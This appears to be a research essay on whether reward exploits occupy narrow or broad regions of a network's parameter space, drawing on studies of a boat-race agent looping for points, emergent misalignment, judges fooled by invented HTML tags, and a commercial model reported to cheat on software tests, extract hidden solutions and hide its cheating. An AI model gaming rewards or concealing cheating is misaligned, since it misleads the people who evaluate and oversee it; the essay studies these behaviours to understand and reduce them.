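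One test of this used a chain of 16 small parity steps. A model that has learned only the answer format gets each step right about half the time, so it completes the chain about once in 65,536 attempts. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, was first trained on 1,024 examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then left it stuck at a reward of 0.1, the credit for a correctly formatted answer. When it was given partial solutions during reinforcement learning, it learned the whole task in under 700 iterations.

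The stuck run also shows that partial credit works only if earning it brings the model closer to a correct chain. Here the model could collect its 0.1 without doing so. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that rewarding a strict answer format could hinder exploration and worsen results. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a graph search task to test methods with denser rewards, diversity incentives and better credit assignment. None of them worked when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier problems to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm.

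### Which small regions are within reach

Training can reach a small region if the objective scores that region above its surroundings, a series of detectable improvements leads there from the starting point within the training budget, and the steps can settle there. The region's volume matters mainly when the objective doesn't favor one region over another.

Developers supply the easier problems and partial solutions that lead to the behaviour they want. It is somewhat reassuring that nobody does this for an extreme optimum, because training would have to find a path there that the objective happens to reward.

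The smile counter has a gradual path to its optimum, because slightly smaller faces score slightly higher. If a system produces faces of different sizes, training can favour the smaller ones, and the same is true at the next size down. Molecular smiley faces would then be at the bottom of a long slope in the loss, even if very few settings of the weights produce them.

Suppose instead that the counter had a bug that gave the maximum score to one string of 20 lowercase letters. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, and a near match would earn nothing. A system that guessed at random would practically never find the right string, even though it would earn more than any number of smiles. But a system that had read about the bug during pretraining could use what it had read to choose its guesses.

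## Do reward exploits occupy narrow or broad regions of parameter space?

A *reward exploit* is behaviour that earns high measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. A system could exploit the smile counter by making its smiles ever smaller, or by typing the 20-letter string that triggers the bug. These two exploits may occupy vastly different amounts of parameter space. If the system's weights changed a little, it would probably still make small smiles, but it might get one letter of the string wrong and earn no reward.

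### Measuring an exploit's breadth

A fair comparison needs two networks with the same architecture and the same measured reward, one that uses the exploit and one that does the task as intended. The experimenter changes each network's weights by increasing amounts and records how far they can move before the reward drops by, say, a tenth. If the starting rewards differed, the result might only reflect how much each network had learned, since basin volume usually shrinks as the loss falls.

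Measuring reward alone isn't enough to tell how broad an exploit's region is, because a change to the weights might turn an exploiting network into one that does the task as intended and gets the same reward. The experimenter also has to record when the exploit itself disappears.

The region around an exploit can be broad for random weight changes but narrow in the worst direction. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 10,000 in one direction and 0.01 in every other. The average curvature is about 0.02, so the weights can typically move about 700 times as far in a random direction as in the worst one for the same change in the objective. An exploit like this would survive a lot of random noise, but a small amount of training against it could remove it.

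Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a reward exploit. The evidence that exists is indirect.

### A boat that goes nowhere

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question, using a simple game called the boat race. An agent moves around a square track of eight tiles, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point for every step. The designers want it to do laps, but it earns exactly as much by repeatedly stepping off an arrow tile and back on from the correct side. Either way, it enters an arrow tile every second step and gains a net 1 point per two steps.

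The researchers trained ten small networks on the agent's net progress around the track, a score it normally never receives, and all ten learned to do laps. They then moved each network through parameter space in small steps, along directions in which the curvature suggested the measured reward would barely change. Among these directions, they favoured those that made the agent's actions most different from before. A few ordinary gradient steps then recovered any lost reward. Nothing in this procedure referred to the exploit, but three of the ten walks ended at a network whose agent stepped on and off a single arrow and made no net progress.

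In these three cases, a path of roughly constant measured reward led from the intended behaviour to the exploit. This counts against the idea that exploits are isolated points, but we can't tell from it how wide either region is. The walks were also designed to find different behaviour, so random noise might never follow such a path. The other seven walks provide little evidence, since each had only 120 steps to reach the exploit.

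According to an appendix to the same paper, a network trained on the measured reward alone finds the exploit by itself, which is why the researchers used the hidden score. Laps and the exploit earn the same reward, so something other than the final reward must favour the exploit. Simplicity is a good candidate. An agent that starts just before an arrow needs the right move on only two tiles for the exploit, but on all eight for a lap. If a policy picked one of the four possible moves at random for each tile, its chance of having the right moves would be 1 in 16 for the exploit and 1 in 65,536 for laps. A neural network's random policies aren't uniform like this, but the example shows how an unwanted behaviour can easily have the larger volume.

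### Habits that work everywhere

In many exploits, as in the boat race, a short rule replaces a longer piece of competent behaviour. The rule "find out how the answer will be checked and satisfy the check" could work on thousands of different tasks. Elliott and colleagues suggested something similar about agents that seek resources.

The best measurements of a general bad habit come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area starts to behave badly in others. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

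They then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, which was surprisingly hard. Adding good advice from other areas didn't help much. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Diluting the bad advice to one part in twelve removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

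This gave them a narrow solution to compare with the general one. They did so for three kinds of adapter, a small set of trainable numbers added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. To test efficiency, they scaled each adapter up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general adapter reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a smaller size. To test stability, they replaced part of each adapter $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to it:

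$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

The loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one at every noise level $\varepsilon$ and for all three kinds of adapter. Continuing training without the penalty also turned the narrow solution back into the general one.

Oddly, "give bad advice about everything" fits medical examples better than "give bad advice about medicine". One reply to the post suggested that the narrow model incurs a large loss whenever it fails to recognise a medical question. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 50%, while the narrow model gives it 60% on 95% of the questions but only 0.1% on the rest, where it makes this mistake. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 57%, but its average loss is 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the general model. Another commenter doubted this explanation because language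 models are very good at recognising medical content.

If the explanation is right, it also applies to exploits. A model that cheats only under certain conditions has to recognise those conditions, unlike one that cheats wherever it can.

This experiment is close to the measurement we want, but it tests bad advice instead of a reward exploit and has other important gaps. The two solutions didn't have equal loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The noise was also proportional to the size of the adapter. Since the narrow adapters were typically larger, they probably received larger absolute changes, which may explain some of their apparent fragility. Finally, the noise affected only the adapters, not the whole model's weights.

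In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives to the general solution. They found no strong runs that behaved better outside the training area at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution dominates, although other methods might find better solutions.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but concluded that it is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and evaluations. In its first experiments, a few good examples undid the misalignment almost immediately. This doesn't contradict the stability test, because a solution can tolerate random noise and still disappear after a little training in the right direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)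 describes why emergent misalignment generalizes so broadly as an open question.

Exploits in recent commercial models also look like general tendencies. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a varied set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide its cheating.

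METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

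The 24-fold difference shows how much cheating can distort a score. The difference and the variety of methods also strongly suggest that training can reach exploits, and that this model hadn't just memorized one lucky output. But training can reach a narrow region if a slope leads to it, so the result doesn't show how broad the region is. METR also tested the finished model on METR's own tasks, so its figures don't show which rewards during training led the model to cheat.

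### Exploits that need precision

Other exploits work only if the output is exactly right. Suppose one requires a sequence of 200 tokens, and the model gets each token right with a probability of 99%. It completes the sequence 13% of the time. If a change in the weights reduces the lead of each correct token by 1.1 logits (the scores that determine token probabilities), the probability per token falls only to about 97%, but the model now completes the sequence just 0.25% of the time. A modest movement in parameter space has therefore cut the expected reward by a factor of about 50.

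But an exploit that requires an exact output may occupy a narrow region when the model first learns it and a much broader one after further training. If training continues until each correct token has a lead of 10 logits, the model completes the sequence 99% of the time, and reducing each lead by 1.1 logits lowers this only to 97%.

Intended behaviour can be fragile too. In another experiment, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues changed the weights of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. Following one path through parameter space changed the robot's actions but preserved its reward, while random weight changes that altered its actions by the same amount reduced its reward by more than half. Running takes precise coordination, so a sharp drop in reward nearby in parameter space doesn't show that a behaviour is an exploit.

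The strongest case that exploits are narrow comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that exploits often correspond to sharp peaks in the measured reward. If two answers are nearly the same, they should deserve nearly the same reward. When a reward model (a network trained to imitate human preferences) scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. They prove that the reward model's extra loss is at least

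$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

Here $P$ is the probability that two answers drawn from the policy lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in measured reward. Their true rewards can differ by at most $L\delta$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 10\%$, the extra loss is at least 0.025 nats. Another result shows that flat peaks in parameter space make such pairs rare, but it assumes continuous actions and Gaussian noise, neither of which applies to language models.

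The researchers tested the idea on a language model with a billion weights, trained to summarize posts. At several points in training, they made 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest fall in reward as a measure of sharpness. Once the reward had levelled off, sharpness declined along with the gradient's size and the reward model's error.

In a second experiment, small models solved school mathematics problems and another language model judged their answers. A model with half a billion weights learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the exploit took hold. Penalising large gradients prevented much of this:

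| Training method | True accuracy, 0.5 billion weights | True accuracy, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Penalty for large gradients | 41.0% | 67.8% |

This is good evidence that avoiding steep regions protects against this kind of exploit. It is weaker evidence that the exploit occupies a narrow region, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare an exploit with honest behaviour at the same measured reward. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, whether narrow or wide, so a growing gradient suggests that training was climbing a steep slope, which would help it reach the exploit. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward might have flat peaks where the behaviour is wrong. Their penalty could then encourage exploits, although they saw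 no sign of this in their experiments.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces exploits in image generators to sharp regions of the reward landscape, where the reward behaves as it does under adversarial attack. It reports that flattening those regions made training more robust, though the evidence is mostly automated scores. Its argument starts from sharpness in the space of generated images, and an exploit can be narrow there but broad in parameter space. Perhaps only a very particular texture fools a reward model, but a generator that has learned to put that texture in every picture could keep doing so after small changes to its weights.

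*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware minimization to reinforcement learning on language models. It cites an earlier finding that policies at flatter peaks are more robust to disturbances to their actions, surroundings and rewards. An exploit at a flat peak would presumably be more robust too.

### The neighbourhood of a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from pretrained weights, so the volume that matters is the volume nearby. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how much of this neighbourhood contains models that are better at a given task. They added random noise to all the weights, typically 1,000 times per model, and defined the density of solutions as

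$$\delta(m) = P\big(\text{score after noise} \ge \text{original score} + m\big)$$

In models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random weight changes that improved accuracy rose steadily with model size, and for some tasks it was more than half. By contrast, a randomly initialized model has almost no chance of matching even a very small trained model.

The density was high enough for random sampling to replace training. Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although each answer takes more computation because it uses 50 copies. The method failed on models without pretraining and helped very small pretrained models little or not at all.

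A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why. They trained small networks to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. When a network had been trained on many kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. Random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect. After varied pretraining, nearby weights seem to produce variations on what the network has already learned.

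That is a reason to expect some exploits to be dense as well. Language models are trained on text about people cheating on tests and gaming targets. If a random change can make a model better at mathematics, another might make it more likely to look for the answer key. Selecting by score would then favor that change. Among 5,000 noisy copies, an exploit with a density of one in 1,000 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 0.5% for one with a density of one in a million.

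Gan and Isola's results also show that a score can rise without a matching gain in ability. On school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained 12.3 percentage points by correctly answering problems it had previously got wrong, and 19.0 points by putting correct answers in the format the checker required. Following the format isn't an exploit, since the designers asked for it. But a region of parameter space that produces the required format was at least as easy to find as one with better reasoning.

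Gan and Isola didn't look for exploits, and their tasks gave a model little opportunity to cheat. Their improved models were also specialists that tended to do worse on other tasks, so the results don't show that models that cheat across many tasks are common near the pretrained weights. The benefits levelled off with more samples, and Gan and Isola suggest that larger improvements may require moving further from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could be rare again. Elaborate exploits might also require moving further away and be rare there.

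Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, connect this density to the breadth of particular behaviours. They trained 18 language models to show nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or repeating the last word of the input. None was an exploit. For each behaviour, they trained one fixed vector per layer and added it to the model's internal values for every input. They then measured how far they could change these vectors before the behaviour weakened.

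Rotating the vectors by up to 34° in an arbitrary direction left the typical behaviour with at least 90% of its strength. For the four style behaviours, such as language or persona, the limit was only 13° when the rotation was towards the vectors for another style. So a behaviour that looks broad under random changes can be much narrower in the directions that lead to a competing behaviour.

These widths are in the space of internal values rather than weights, so Gröger and colleagues checked whether they predict what random changes to the weights will find. In the eight models where the search found at least one improved copy, the correlation was 0.43. Across all the models, the search found an improved copy for 17% of the widest quarter of behaviours and none of the narrowest quarter. This moderate correlation supports the link between breadth and density, but the search still missed many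 fairly broad behaviours.

They also taught the models a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules can't be learned from ordinary text. For these tasks, the part of an adapter that was the same for every input preserved 74% of the improvement, compared with 88% for the styles. An exploit that always makes answers longer or more confident resembles a style, while one that requires a different secret code for every question is more like the lookup table and probably requires more precise weights.

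Search with random noise can favour broad peaks over narrow ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models with evolution strategies. These methods score many noisy copies of a model and move the weights towards the copies that did best. In effect, they maximise the average reward over a cloud of nearby weights, and a peak much narrower than the cloud adds little to that average.

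Suppose the reward for an exploit falls off as a bell curve in $k$ directions, and the curve is ten times as wide as the noise. Averaging over the noise multiplies the peak reward by

$$1.01^{-k/2}$$

With 10 sensitive directions, 95% of the reward remains, but with 1,000, only 0.7% does. Evolution strategies should therefore find exploits that need precise settings in a few directions but miss those that need them in many.

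Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. We would expect this if many of the exploits that reinforcement learning finds are narrow. But the two methods differ in other ways, and noise makes it harder to optimise the reward precisely, whether the exploits are narrow or broad.

### Which exploits are likely to be broad

Breadth probably depends more on what an exploit requires than on whether anyone intended it:

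| Kind of exploit | Example | Likely breadth |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that pays off in many tasks | Looking for the checker and satisfying it | Broad, because one rule works everywhere |
| A constant bias in the output | Smaller smiles, or longer answers | Broad, because the same small shift works for every input |
| A habit limited to certain conditions | Cheating only in one programming language | Narrower, because the model must recognise the conditions |
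| An exact output | The 20-letter string | Narrow at first, broader if training continues |
| A separate exact output for each case | A different secret code for every question | Narrow, because the weights must store every code |

These are guesses from indirect evidence, and I am most confident about the last. The table doesn't cover exploits that a model finds by searching while it runs, because the weights then only have to encode the search procedure rather than the exploit itself.

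The boat race would be a cheap place to test the guesses, since the networks have fewer than 16,000 weights and the exploit pays exactly as well as laps. For language models, one could use programming tasks in which recognising the visible tests and hard-coding their answers earns as much as solving the problem, with hidden tests to tell the two apart. The experiment would go like this:

1. From the same starting weights, train about 20 networks to use each kind of exploit and 20 to do the task as intended, until all have equal measured reward.
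2. Measure how far the weights can move, in random and in worst-case directions, before each network loses its reward or changes its behaviour. Scale the changes to the size of the weights in each layer.
3. Add noise to the starting weights many times and count how often each behaviour appears.
4. Train new networks from the starting weights on the measured reward alone, and count which behaviour they learn.

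If the second and third steps showed that exploits were narrow and rare, and training seldom found them in the fourth, the volume argument would have its first direct support. If they were narrow but training found them anyway, the slope of the reward would matter more than volume. If they were as broad as the intended behaviour, volume would not keep training away from them.

For rare exploits, the third step takes the most computation. A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 copies requires testing about 300,000 of them. That is easy for the boat race but takes a lot of computation for a large language model.
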